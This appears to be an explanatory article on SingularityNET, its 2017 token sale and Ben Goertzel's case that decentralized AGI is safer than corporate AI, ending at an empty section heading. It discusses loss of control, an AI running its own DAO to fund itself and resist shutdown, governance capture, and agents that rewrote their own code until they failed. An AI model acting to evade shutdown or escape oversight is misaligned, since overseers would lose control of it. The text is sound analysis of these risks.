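# Blockchain-based AI networks as a safer alternative to corporate AGI: SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

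## Background: blockchains, tokens and the founding of SingularityNET

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and several partners founded SingularityNET in 2017 as an online marketplace for artificial intelligence services. Developers offer AI programs on it, and customers pay for their use with a digital coin. The payments run through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep under common rules. The founders wanted the marketplace to grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to handle about the full range of intellectual tasks people can. They argued that AGI would be safer on an open network than inside a company such as Google. In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, though Ocean left the next year.

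### One payment on a blockchain

Suppose Maria owes Tomas 2 tokens for translating a letter. A token is a tradable unit that exists only as an entry on a blockchain. If Maria paid by bank transfer, the bank would change two numbers in its private books. With a blockchain, thousands of computers called nodes each hold a copy of the same ledger.

Maria's wallet program writes a message, in effect "move 2 tokens from Maria to Tomas", and signs it with a secret key, a long number that only Maria holds. Any node can check the signature against a matching public number without access to the secret key. The nodes also check that Maria has 2 tokens to spend. They bundle the message with other recent payments into a block, use a fixed procedure to decide which block comes next, and add it to the ledger. If Maria began with 10 tokens and Tomas with none, every copy of the ledger now shows 8 for Maria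 and 2 for Tomas. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old payment breaks all the later fingerprints, and the other nodes reject the altered copy.

This checking is slow. *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Lopes and Alexandre, 2018) puts the time to confirm a payment on Bitcoin, the first blockchain, at about 60 minutes. Ethereum, the blockchain SingularityNET's founders chose to build on, could then process about 15 transactions a second.

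Ethereum added the smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that moves tokens or changes records when its conditions are met. Maria could send the 2 tokens to a contract that pays Tomas once Maria signs a receipt, and refunds Maria if a week passes without one. Every node runs the same program on the same inputs and arrives at the same balances, so they need no middleman to hold the money. Lee, in *This company wants to grow AI by using blockchain*, an early report on SingularityNET, credited smart contracts with "virtually eliminating counter-party risks". That goes too far even for Maria and Tomas, because the translating happens off-chain, on Tomas's computer, where no node checks it. Maria can read the translation, never sign, and get the refund. If the contract instead paid Tomas on delivery of any file at all, Tomas could send gibberish. The ledger reliably records that 2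 tokens moved and that a certain key signed for them, but it records nothing about the quality of the translation.

SingularityNET's own coin, the AGI token (later replaced by AGIX), was a smart contract on Ethereum that stored a list of accounts and their balances, along with rules for changing the balances. It followed a common template, ERC-20, so that existing wallets and exchanges could handle it. In *The SAFT Project*, Batiz-Benet, Clayburgh and Santori (2017) defined tokens as digital assets used in connection with decentralized services, applications and communities. That definition is so broad that what a holder can do with a token depends entirely on the project that issues it.

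### Three meanings of "decentralized"

SingularityNET has used the word "decentralized" in nearly everything it has published, and the word can refer to control, computation or ownership. Control is decentralized when no single person or organization can decide what the system does or rewrite its rules. Decentralized computation means only that the work runs on many machines in many places. Ownership is decentralized when many people hold the assets, here the tokens.

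Any one of these can exist without the others. A large search engine runs on machines all over the world, but one board of directors controls it. A token can have fifty thousand owners while ten of them hold most of the supply, and if each token carries one vote, those ten also have control.

The Innovator (2017), describing SingularityNET shortly before its token sale, explained that a blockchain's distributed structure is meant to keep any single party from controlling the network. This applies to the ledger, but not to the AI programs, which run off-chain on whatever machines their developers choose, or to the organization that writes the marketplace's software and initially sets its policies.

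### Goertzel's plans before blockchain

Goertzel wanted a decentralized AI long before blockchains existed. He told Cointelegraph (*'In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized'*) that he came to this view between 1993 and 1995 and wrote his first decentralized AI code a year later, in a test version of Java. In 1995 he also put up a web page announcing a future run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023, *OpenCog Hyperon*). His model was the early internet. He told Shapira (*Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*) that he pictured the nodes of one AI running on machines around the world and coordinating "with no central owner or controller", which would decentralize both computation and control.

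Goertzel found company on the Extropy email list, which in the late 1990s was a center of online discussion about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to radically change the human condition, for instance by ending aging. The circle also included cryptographers. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract", wrote for the Extropians' magazine, and Hal Finney, who received the first Bitcoin payment in 2009, was a regular on the list. The list's heavily libertarian politics annoyed Goertzel, who described himself as "sort of an anarcho-socialist", but he hired one of its fiercest libertarians, Sasha Chislenko, for Webmind, the AI company he started in New York in 1997. Another acquaintance from the list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a talk at Webmind telling the staff to stop what they were doing. He later became the best-known advocate of the view that AGI will probably kill everyone.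 The dispute over whether Goertzel's approach is safe thus began well over a decade before SingularityNET was founded.

Webmind was supposed to run large numbers of pattern-recognizing software agents across the internet. Early designs for a worldwide version combined strong encryption with distributed processing, and Goertzel and colleagues consider them a forerunner of some later blockchains. Most of this account is recollection from decades later, though a description Goertzel wrote while the company was running presents Webmind as a system of networked Java agents. He and his friends also considered decentralized money but dropped the idea because they expected it to be too slow to compete with Visa and Mastercard. He says he never thought of copying a ledger of all transactions onto every machine because it so obviously would not scale. Bitcoin uses such a ledger, and the speed problem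 he foresaw remains.

Webmind closed on April 2, 2001. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), an essay written a week later, describes the experience of taking a technology company bankrupt. The hardware and networks of the time could not support a useful AI made of scattered agents, so Webmind's successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, was a more conventional program built on similar ideas. In 2008 the team released large parts of it as open-source software under the name OpenCog. The decentralized part of the plan was not practical until Ethereum became available.

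### The founding and the white paper

On his CV, Goertzel (2021) calls himself SingularityNET's "chief founder", and its chief executive and chief scientist from 2017. He was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes humanlike robots, from 2014 to 2019. Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* credits the idea to Goertzel and David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and names Simone Giacomelli of the firm Vulpem as another co-founder. Built on Cardano, a directory of blockchain projects, lists three corresponding founding bodies: the OpenCog Foundation, Hanson Robotics and Vulpem. Outsiders did not always distinguish between these organizations. Lee's report, for example, introduced SingularityNET simply as Hanson Robotics' new project.

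The founders set out their plan in a white paper, the document blockchain projects usually use to introduce themselves to buyers. In the abstract, reprinted in Inverse's *Sophia the Robot is Crowdfunding AI 'Global Brain' to Make Herself Smarter*, they promised an open-source protocol and a set of smart contracts that would let anyone add an AI service to the network and receive tokens for its use. AI programs would also pay one another for services. Lopes and Alexandre give the example of a customer who wants software to find profanity in news articles, some of which are in foreign languages. The profanity detector pays a translation program out of its own earnings, without the customer having to arrange it.

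The founders hoped that a "coordinated Artificial General Intelligence" would form from such exchanges. In a presentation that Ingham reported in *Hanson Robotics*, Goertzel used AlphaGo, a narrow AI that plays Go, as an example. He said that when AlphaGo needs geometry, it should be able to consult another AI that can do geometry. It is uncertain whether many narrow programs joined by payments would add up to a general one, and Goertzel did not claim that the market alone would achieve this. He told Bitcoin Magazine that the platform "doesn't eliminate the need for fundamental algorithmic work" on reasoning, learning and memory. The marketplace was meant to provide an environment in which AGI might develop, while the AGI design itself would come from research such as OpenCog.

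The white paper also stated that no small set of powerful institutions should dominate the benefits of AI, that the technology should be "benevolent according to human standards", and that the network should reward "beneficial players". The abstract does not explain who would judge what is beneficial. Governance was to start out centralized in a non-profit SingularityNET Foundation under the core team and associated companies. Token holders would get votes later, and the Foundation was eventually supposed to become a fully democratic organization, according to Invest In Blockchain's summary of the plan. SingularityNET (2019), a second version of the white paper, repeated the aims of shared benefits and benevolence in nearly the same words.

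SingularityNET's team told Bitcoin Magazine that it would fully deploy the platform in 2018. After the token sale, Invest In Blockchain found that all eight lines of development were still at an early test stage and that there was "no concrete product".

### Sophia as spokesperson

Many people first heard of SingularityNET through Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot with an expressive human face. Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship in October 2017, which drew worldwide press coverage. Goertzel took the robot to blockchain events that fall, including the Ethereal Summit in San Francisco. In November, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, Hanson Robotics presented SingularityNET through a debate between Sophia and a second robot modeled on Albert Einstein, with Goertzel between them making the case for the project. According to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help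 fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017), Sophia made the first announcement of the token sale there. A promotional video followed. The caption of a conference photograph that Human Rights Watch later published gives the robot's title as "Chief Humanoid, Hanson Robotics & SingularityNET".

Buyers could learn little from the appearances about the network, which did not exist yet. The endorsement was also internal, since Goertzel ran research at the company that built the robot and David Hanson had co-founded both ventures. Sophia did have some technical link to the project, because the founders planned to use the robot as a test case and an early customer for the marketplace's AI services. But publicity was plainly part of the appeal. In the 2019 white paper, SingularityNET gave Sophia's "global media presence" as one reason to keep experimenting with that robot when other robots or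 on-screen characters could have served. Invest In Blockchain noticed that some websites named Sophia as a team member for marketing purposes, while SingularityNET's own team page did not.

### The token sale of December 2017

SingularityNET sold its tokens at the height of a boom in initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which projects raise money by selling new tokens to the public. Davies (2017), in *Bitcoin’s Insane Rise Has Initial Coin Offerings Going Gangbusters*, reported that ICOs had raised more than $4 billion that year by mid-December, despite mounting warnings from US officials about risk and fraud.

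The team first set the sale for December 8. It offered 500 million AGI tokens to private and public buyers for a total of $36 million, or about 7 cents a token. Prospective buyers registered beforehand and entered the amount they hoped to spend. According to the company's press release, which FinSMEs (2017) printed in full, more than 20,000 registrants asked for $361 million worth of tokens. These expressions of interest cost nothing to make, so they are a weak measure of demand. Identity and money-laundering checks cut the pool to 5,000 people.

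The sale eventually opened on December 21. The team gave the details in an email to supporters, which one of them posted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*. For the first 24 hours, each buyer could spend at most 5 ether, Ethereum's own coin, worth roughly $4,000 at that week's prices. The team lifted the limit on December 22, and the remaining tokens sold in 66 seconds. More than 4,000 people took part, paying a total of $36 million in ether. Crowdfund Insider's *SingularityNet Partners With Singapore Fintech NR Capital* also gives 66 seconds.

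According to the press release's headline, SingularityNET raised $36 million in 60 seconds, and that version stuck. The time is off by six seconds, and only part of the money was raised in that minute. The $36 million was the ceiling for private and public sales combined, and thousands of people had already bought on the first day. The total is not in doubt. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel repeated it on his website and credited the success to new collaborators and six months of work on "PR, fundraising, tokenomic design and legalese".

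Buyers of the AGI token received a means of payment for a marketplace that was still being built. According to International Business Times, they could also expect to vote later on the network's policies and how it allocated resources. The token gave them no share in a company. The Foundation was to be a non-profit with no shareholders or dividends, and the token carried no claim on the profits of Hanson Robotics or any other founding body. Fetch.ai's *General Disclaimer and Conditions* similarly states that its own token confers no equity, shares, royalties, or rights to capital or profit. The rights that such tokens do carry are hard to price, and Brummer, Kiviat and Massari note in *What Is the Proper Disclosure for an ICO?* that they call for different considerations from ordinary shares and debt. Shareholders can look at a company's earnings, but buyers of the AGI token had to guess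 how many people would eventually want to use it to pay for AI.

The founders created 1 billion tokens in all. Invest In Blockchain gives the division.

| Recipient | Share of AGI tokens |
|---|---|
| Buyers in the sale | 50% |
| Reward pool | 20% |
| Founders | 18% |
| SingularityNET Foundation | 8% |
| Campaign supporters | 4% |

At the sale price, the founders' portion was worth about $13 million. Ownership was decentralized in that thousands of outsiders held half the supply, but the founders and their Foundation together held about a quarter, enough to influence any vote weighted by tokens. Because there was no working marketplace, buyers could do little with the tokens except keep or resell them. SingularityNET officially asked holders not to trade them for speculation.

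### Hyperon, ASI:Chain and the two later partners

The AGI research that the marketplace was meant to surround is now called Hyperon. It is a redesign, mostly from scratch, of OpenCog, which was too slow and too hard to use. Its central component, the Atomspace, stores knowledge as a web of nodes and links, in which a link can join many nodes or point to other links. Programs in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are part of the same web, so the system can inspect and rewrite its own procedures. Logical reasoning, program evolution (breeding better programs by variation and selection) and neural networks are all supposed to work on this shared store. Goertzel and colleagues expect this mixture to reach human-level AGI, though there is not yet evidence that it will, and they doubt that systems centered on large language models can get there. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that the large-scale infrastructure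 "now basically works" and that the team was moving two decades of prototypes onto it. One early product, an assistant named OmegaClaw, still relies on standard language models for much of its ability.

ASI:Chain is the blockchain that SingularityNET is building to run Hyperon and other AI software across many machines without a central owner. Its smart contracts are to be written in MeTTa, so that the AI and the ledger's rules use the same language. In 2023 the team planned to use MeTTa this way on a different blockchain, Hypercycle. In the 2026 interview, Goertzel said he expected ASI:Chain to launch around the end of that year.

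Fetch.ai, whose token is FET, develops software agents that find services, negotiate and pay on behalf of their users. Ocean Protocol, whose token is OCEAN, built a marketplace where the owners of data can sell access to it.

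## The argument that a decentralized network is safer than a corporate lab

SingularityNET's founders wanted AGI to be both widely shared and benevolent. Achieving one aim would not guarantee the other, because AGI could do harm in at least three ways.

The people who control an AGI could misuse it. A company might order it to ruin competitors, or a government might order it to crush opponents, and the AGI would obey. An AGI could also act against human interests by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns people and most of the solar system into paperclips. Its owners meant no harm but lost control of it. A race between developers could make both misuse and loss of control more likely, because a lab that wants six more months of testing may skip it to keep a rival from launching first.

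Spreading control over an AGI most directly addresses misuse by its owners, since no board or president could give it orders alone. It does much less to prevent loss of control. An AGI with a harmful goal would still pursue it unless its many owners noticed in time, agreed on what to do and had a way to stop it. An open network might ease the race to build AGI by reducing the reward for winning, or intensify it by adding another competitor.

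### The claim from 2017 to 2022

In the white paper, the founders wrote mostly about misuse and monopoly and offered little on loss of control. A later journal paper, whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, used SingularityNET as its case study and went further. It predicted that a decentralized market would let AIs coordinate their actions and so help AI evolve into an AGI that is both highly capable and beneficial.

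Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, hypothesizes that AGI with a democratic, decentralized basis is more likely to become flexible and reflective enough for advanced ethics to emerge. He describes four stages in the ethical development of a mind, human or artificial. The mind starts with erratic empathy, moves through conventional rule-following and reasoned ethics, and may reach a "reflective" stage in which it examines and revises its own principles. An AGI needs freedom to experiment and reflect to get that far. Goertzel sums up the work of the best-funded AI teams as "selling, killing, spying and gambling", and he doubts that companies and armies will allow this freedom, because they want systems that pursue their goals without question.

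This claim about loss of control differs from a common fear among safety researchers, that an AGI will rewrite its own goals. Goertzel fears an AGI that is unable to do so. He offers no test of the hypothesis, and one reason to doubt it is that a marketplace can reward obedience as much as a company does. For example, someone who pays a program to write advertisements wants it to do that rather than reflect. Goertzel expects the first AGIs to develop partly from ordinary commercial AI programs, so if he is right, the ethics of the marketplace would matter a great deal.

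He also explains why publishing the code is not enough. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt argued that the benefits of open-source AGI outweigh the risks, partly because secrecy does not reliably prevent code from being stolen and does nothing to prevent bugs. But by 2021 he had noticed that if the live system learns from private data, its owner can keep control of it even though anyone can read the code. The running system would therefore have to be decentralized too, which he admits is trickier.

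Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) made the broadest case that decentralized AI is safer, in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* All three worked at Algovera, a decentralized-AI company that funded the paper, and they name Algovera alongside SingularityNET as an early success. They discuss the risks at some length, but they ran no experiments, and some of their examples don't show much about blockchains.

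For example, 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare. Management gave up a military contract, but it could change its mind at any time because the employees had no vote. In a DAO, an organization in which smart contracts and member votes control the funds and rules, such a decision would be binding. Clifton and colleagues list several other benefits. People who can sell access to their own data would contribute more varied data, which would reduce bias. A wider range of human trainers would teach AI a wider range of moral views, and public records would make audits easier. The benefit most relevant to loss of control concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. Access to private data and visible financial transactions could make those inferences more accurate.

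The paper also praises two research groups, EleutherAI and the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, for discussing ethics openly. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that neither group governs itself through a blockchain, so any benefit to the groups came from the discussion. Using varied trainers changes whose values an AI learns, but doesn't make it more certain that the AI learns them.

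Governing AI through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) carries serious risks. Someone could take over the DAO by buying up or faking votes. Voters could also leak a technique that might lead to AGI, since all of them would have to know about it to decide whether to proceed. Large groups often fail to act even on problems with known solutions, such as climate change. DAO members may also be unrepresentative of humanity as a whole. In an informal survey of 422 DAO participants, 79% were men between 20 and 40. Finally, the ledger would make loss of control worse if an AI ran its own DAO, because the AI could sell its work, buy data and computing power with the proceeds, and be difficult to shut down.

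### Goertzel's reply to Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2026 AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic proposed a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause in AI development, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. OpenAI published its own plan, and Goertzel answered both companies in an essay, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*.

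As Goertzel describes Anthropic's proposal, several well-funded labs in several countries would agree to stop under the same conditions, and each could check that the others had stopped. The proposal is modeled on arms control, and Anthropic concedes that such treaties took decades to build. Goertzel replies that inspectors can verify a pause only if advanced AI comes from huge training runs on computers that are easy to find. He also points out that AI, unlike nuclear missiles, makes a country richer, so a rich country would be asking poorer ones to give up economic growth along with military power.

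OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI under a federal framework, and wanted defensive uses of AI to develop faster than offensive ones. Goertzel gives three reasons why a model trained for defense may not be used only for defense. Anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can retrain it. The customer decides how to use it, whatever the developer intended. And the customer may be a military that openly promises to go on the offensive. He expects an American lead to do little good because new capabilities spread to others within months. The government evaluator in OpenAI's plan would test models but have no power to block their release.

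The retraining problem is at least as bad for open models, because anyone can download the weights. Much of Goertzel's case therefore depends on showing that his network would differ from such a model.

### Avoiding catastrophe without sharing every value

Researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting AI to do what people want. Goertzel thinks the word mixes up two things: a "warm" sense, in which an AI shares human values and is on humanity's side, and a "cold" sense, in which it may have alien goals but never does anything horrible to people. He argues that humanity needs only the cold kind to survive, and he calls it "acatastrophe".

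He uses "catastrophe" to mean killing, enslaving or tormenting people, or ruining their lives, in the near to medium term. This includes an AI replacing humanity, even if that AI were a magnificent being, but not people freely choosing, over generations, to turn themselves into something else. Once the risk of catastrophe is gone, he hopes for material abundance, which requires an AI that is also inclined to help, and later for stranger futures. The AI does not have to agree with people about art or metaphysics for any of this.

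Goertzel contrasts this with a proposal by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds of AI-caused extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton suggested giving a superintelligence maternal instincts but admitted that he did not know how. Goertzel considers this the hardest possible version of the problem. He would rather rely on an architecture in which people can observe the system's thinking and audit its self-modifications, nobody can steal its abilities, and control is collective.

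The distinction is useful, but the lower standard is harder to meet than it seems. A superintelligence would have to follow "Never do anything horrible to people" in every situation, including those its makers never imagined. Observers and auditors can help as long as they understand the system and can stop it. Once it is far cleverer than they are, its own goals have to restrain it. An AI inclined to help people also already has some of the warm kind of alignment.

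### The seven conditions

Goertzel says that whether decentralized AI is safer than a closed lab depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. He argues that Hyperon running on ASI:Chain would do well on each of them. His reasons vary widely, and only some involve a blockchain.

| Condition | Goertzel's question | Main source of the claimed advantage | What the ledger adds | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
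| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need a giant, easily found computer? | Hyperon's modest hardware needs | Coordination of scattered machines | Race |
| Observability | Can people see what the AGI is doing? | Hyperon's readable reasoning | Public records | Loss of control |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement come gradually or in a leap? | Hyperon's readable reasoning | Nothing specific | Loss of control, race |
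| Forkability | Can someone make off with a working copy? | Network size | Identities, reputations, deposits | Misuse |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a copy? | Network size | Nothing specific | Misuse |
| Offense and defense | Does an early edge help attackers or defenders more? | Network size | Records of where software came from | Misuse |
| Stewardship | Are those in charge well-meaning and competent? | Governance | Voting and rules | Misuse |

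A large, readable and well-governed network would provide most of what Goertzel promises even without a blockchain, because the ledger is not the main source of any advantage in the table.

Observability depends on how Hyperon reasons. A large language model's reasoning is spread over billions of numbers, so researchers mostly have to guess its goals from its behavior. With Hyperon, an inspector could in principle read the chain of inferences behind a decision, look up related knowledge in the Atomspace, and trace where the system's attention went. People can also read the programs Hyperon evolves, which are ordinary code. Goertzel does not claim to know how fast an AGI would improve itself, but he thinks people would have a better chance of following the process if it happened in small, legible steps.

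Goertzel calls the forkability condition the crux. Forking an AI means copying all or part of it and running the copy separately for one's own ends. This is easy with an open neural network, which anyone can download, retrain to remove its safety habits, and run. Goertzel argues that someone who copied Hyperon would get much less, because "a defector can copy the code but not the living network". The copy would lack the constantly updated shared knowledge, the other AI agents it could call on, and the reputations and deposits that hold the network together. The original's lead over the copy would grow as more people and machines joined, which he calls lead-scaling. Meanwhile, thousands of participants would look for attacks and fix weaknesses in the open.

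On stewardship, he argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state pursues its own dominance. A network's aims would blend those of its participants, which he considers closer to the general good.

These conditions form a single path. If AGI can run on ordinary computers, nobody can keep it closed, and the only choice is among kinds of open system. If copies are weak, the remaining question is who governs the original. If the original stays ahead, its defenders can contain the copies. Goertzel sees this path ending in a collective superintelligence under a constitution. He adds that every path, open or closed, still has to produce an AI that does not cause a catastrophe. The architecture determines only who must do this, who can check the work, and who can intervene when something goes wrong.

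### Three assumptions behind the argument

The path begins with an AGI that does not need giant data centers. Goertzel argues that Hyperon can do without them by using predictive coding, a way of training neural networks in which each part learns mainly from local signals. The usual method, backpropagation, sends corrections back through the entire network, which favors large numbers of chips packed closely together. Local learning might tolerate slower connections between ordinary computers. But as Goertzel told Shapira, academics have explored alternatives to backpropagation for some time without scaling them up. He also said in that interview that his team needed "a lot more compute", which was one of his reasons for starting OpenBGI, a new project with a for-profit and a non-profit arm. OpenBGI is meant to use server farms as well as people's phones and laptops. Even OmegaClaw depends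 on language models of the kind companies train in big data centers.

Even if Goertzel is right about the hardware, the pause he calls unenforceable would be so partly because of his own work. He writes that the chokepoint is gone "in the world this architecture brings about", so Hyperon itself would help to remove it. He can defend this if others are about to find the same low-compute route to AGI. If they would otherwise need ten more years, publishing it would remove ten years in which a verified pause could have worked. If AGI does need giant data centers after all, governments can still monitor them, and a network of laptops is unlikely to reach AGI first.

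Hyperon also has to work at scale. When Shapira interviewed Goertzel, the move to large-scale infrastructure was unfinished, and OmegaClaw had not yet received its planned system of beneficial goals. Some OmegaClaw agents rewrote their own code until they stopped functioning, and others misunderstood the user and did something useless. The team sensibly responded by having agents test each change on a clone first. But these agents were too weak to be dangerous, so they provide little evidence about whether people could follow the reasoning of a much stronger system. An inspector can check ten steps of logic, but nobody has shown that inspectors could keep up with millions of steps by a mind faster than theirs. The language model inside OmegaClaw is also as hard to interpret as any other.

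The third assumption is that a large network improves faster than copies of it. As an illustration, if the network became 10% more capable each month and a stolen copy only 2%, the network would be about two and a half times as capable as the copy after a year. But if the thief were a government with its own data centers and engineers, the copy might also improve by 10% a month, and the network would never pull ahead. More participants bring more ideas, but also more disputes and more poor contributions to filter out. Goertzel asked language models to put his argument into mathematical form and was unsure how much that added. He considered running simulations but decided he already had enough to do. There are not yet any real figures to replace the 10% and 2%.

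### What Goertzel concedes

Even a network that stays far ahead of its copies might not be safe from all of them. Goertzel imagines a terrorist group with some scientists and an AGI one-tenth as intelligent as the network. If that AGI is good enough to design a bioweapon, the group could release the weapon, wait in a bunker for a month and then take over what is left. The defenders have to be good enough in every field, because the attackers need an edge in only one. The damage would also be harder to repair than a hacked computer, because a released virus can't be recalled.

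Goertzel answers that corporate secrecy would not reliably prevent this either, because spies steal secrets and engineers reverse-engineer other people's systems. He allows for two exceptions: an AGI that nobody can ever shrink to run outside a giant facility, and a worldwide surveillance regime. He skips over the cases in between. Secrecy that fails to stop two or three governments may still stop thousands of small groups, and the number of people who can try matters a lot with bioweapons.

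He also admits that a determined state could rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it. His promised Part 2 proposes a way to make copying harder. He calls capture of the network's governance "a live, unsolved engineering problem". The best-funded participants tend to distort open projects, and where votes depend on tokens, large holders can take over. ASI:Chain is supposed to limit this by giving weight to reputation and putting some decisions outside any majority's control, but he has no proven design.

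Given these concessions, the argument is strongest where a few executives or officials would otherwise control an AGI and might abuse it. It is much weaker where the threat is small groups that want to do as much damage as possible.

### The debate with Shapira

Better governance does not determine what goals an AGI will have. Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk and is much more pessimistic than Goertzel, questioned him about this in 2026. But both think a superintelligence could kill everyone, and Goertzel thinks a much weaker AI could too, for example if buggy code got control of a military's weapons. Both consider 2029 a good guess for the arrival of AGI. Goertzel expects AI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months after that, which would leave a network of voters very little time to notice a problem and agree on a response.

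Shapira asked what would keep a world of many superhuman AIs in balance. Goertzel expects them to form what he calls a "mindplex", which is more unified than a society but less so than a single mind. He argues that AIs that share ideas can solve more hard problems than AIs that hide things from one another. Shapira then asked whether a good future would require each AI to care about people, or whether having to coexist would be enough. Goertzel said the AIs would care if they were built properly. He agreed that combining selfish, power-seeking AIs might not help much, and later added that a mindplex could be malevolent too.

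This is very close to the safety critics' objection. Spreading the ownership of an AGI changes who can give it orders but doesn't fix a flawed design, because the AGI's goals come from its design and training.

The two disagreed more sharply about how likely such a flaw is. Shapira brought up the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Goertzel called it "dishonest and misleading", although he accepted that it is probably true in principle. He objected that people will make AGI out of their own culture and raise it as they do children, not pick a mind at random. He said a random child wouldn't love him, but his own children aren't random. Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said developers would have to build it into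 an AGI too and make compassion one of its highest goals. They would then raise the AGI by working with it on things that help people. He considers this a big engineering job, but the same kind of problem as other big engineering jobs.

Goertzel has also tried to prove some of this mathematically. He argues that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. The argument applies only to systems capable enough to simulate the effects of a change to their own code before making it. Goertzel told Shapira that he had not managed to prove the same for a system that is barely at the human level. He also could not convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would probably become kind. He worries most about the period between the first AGI and superintelligence, which his argument does not cover.

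To explain why decentralization matters in that period, Goertzel asked whether one should be more afraid of many different groups around the world, each with its own AGI, or of Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each controlling a big one. This question is about how people might misuse AGI. To prevent loss of control, he proposed compassionate design and a good upbringing. A company could provide both, but he doubts that companies will because they are after profit. The network would help prevent loss of control indirectly, by putting people with better motives in charge, so the argument still depends on the unsolved problem of governance.

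Shapira also asked Goertzel whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could. Goertzel said he would, since he expected his own group to reach AGI first either way. The network he founded is therefore part of the race to AGI.

### An independent case for many AGIs

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue for decentralization without relying on every AGI to be kind. They start from the idea that civilization is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that constantly make requests of one another, mostly by voluntary agreement. Nobody designed its goals, and it has no single goal that could go terribly wrong. It serves human interests, though imperfectly, because people tend to agree only to exchanges that they expect to benefit from. They think the safest course is to add many separate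 AGIs with different purposes to this system, so that none can dominate the others.

Peterson and colleagues compare creating many AGIs to the division of power in the US Constitution. Rather than look for a perfect ruler, the framers divided power between institutions that would obstruct one another, accepting slower government in return for protection against tyranny. Peterson and colleagues think that people who try to give one supreme AGI exactly the right values are looking for a benevolent dictator. They argue that if developers have enough control over the first AGI to choose its goals, they also have enough to stop it from taking over, and should use that control to create many AGIs.

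This is a good reply to a developer who has such control, but it doesn't help one who has none. The paper also agrees with Bostrom that AGI is more likely to arrive suddenly than gradually, and that a sudden arrival is more dangerous. One system might then be far ahead before there was anything to balance it. The paper also acknowledges that people benefit from voluntary exchange only while they have something to offer, and that AGI could make human labor worthless. It proposes giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Without some such property, AGIs might keep one another in check but have no reason to deal with people.

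Checks and balances between AGIs also require computers that an AGI cannot easily break into. Peterson and colleagues see a use for blockchains here, though a different one from SingularityNET's. Bitcoin and Ethereum hold money and are under constant attack, so insecure software on them fails early and in public. Hackers took about $60 million worth of ether from one early smart contract, The DAO. Peterson and colleagues hope that programs that survive these attacks can become the basis for secure computing elsewhere. They don't suggest running an AGI on Ethereum. They estimate that trustworthy custom hardware would have at most a tenth of the performance of ordinary chips, and that Ethereum has at most a ten-thousandth of the performance of that custom hardware.

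Their argument and Goertzel's only partly support each other. They expect rivalry and secure boundaries to restrain AGIs with different goals, while he told Shapira that the AGIs had better be compassionate from the start.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 the race became the main subject of public argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the leaders of some other large AI companies had added their support.

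Goertzel (2026) responded two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He grants that much of what the companies say is reasonable, including that the risks are real and that the industry is not being careful enough. But he thinks their sincere worry is mixed with self-interest and elitism, which he explains with a theory of human nature. In his account, evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded impulses, life in large societies has upset the balance between them, and people cope by telling themselves flattering stories about their own motives. He sees evil as something that happens to people, companies and nations when they are pushed out of balance, usually by a struggle over limited resources. He says that he, too, has succumbed to grandiosity more than once.

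A slowdown can make people safer even if the company proposing it has selfish reasons, so this doesn't answer Amodei's main point. Goertzel's theory even gives the proposal some support, because if struggle over limited resources pushes people and companies into grandiosity, a less frantic race should bring out less of it. His stronger objection is that nobody can enforce a pause once AGI no longer depends on giant data centers, which he had already argued in response to Anthropic's earlier plan.

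Other proposals address the race without a network like Goertzel's. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report proposing that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that superintelligence takes perhaps a decade to develop instead of a single year. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace, with members who represent the diversity of humanity and answer to neither the labs nor national governments. The assembly would also take the decision away from a few companies, and its members would not need to own tokens.

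## How the SingularityNET marketplace handles a paid AI service

SingularityNET opened its marketplace in 2019 so that developers could sell the use of their AI programs. The marketplace is older and simpler than the system in Goertzel's safety argument, which concerns an AGI that does not exist yet, on a blockchain that has not launched. The Sociable reported at the time that the team did not yet consider blockchain control crucial but expected it to become critical as AI grew more powerful. Following one purchase is the easiest way to see how much control the marketplace gives developers and buyers.

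### Registering a service

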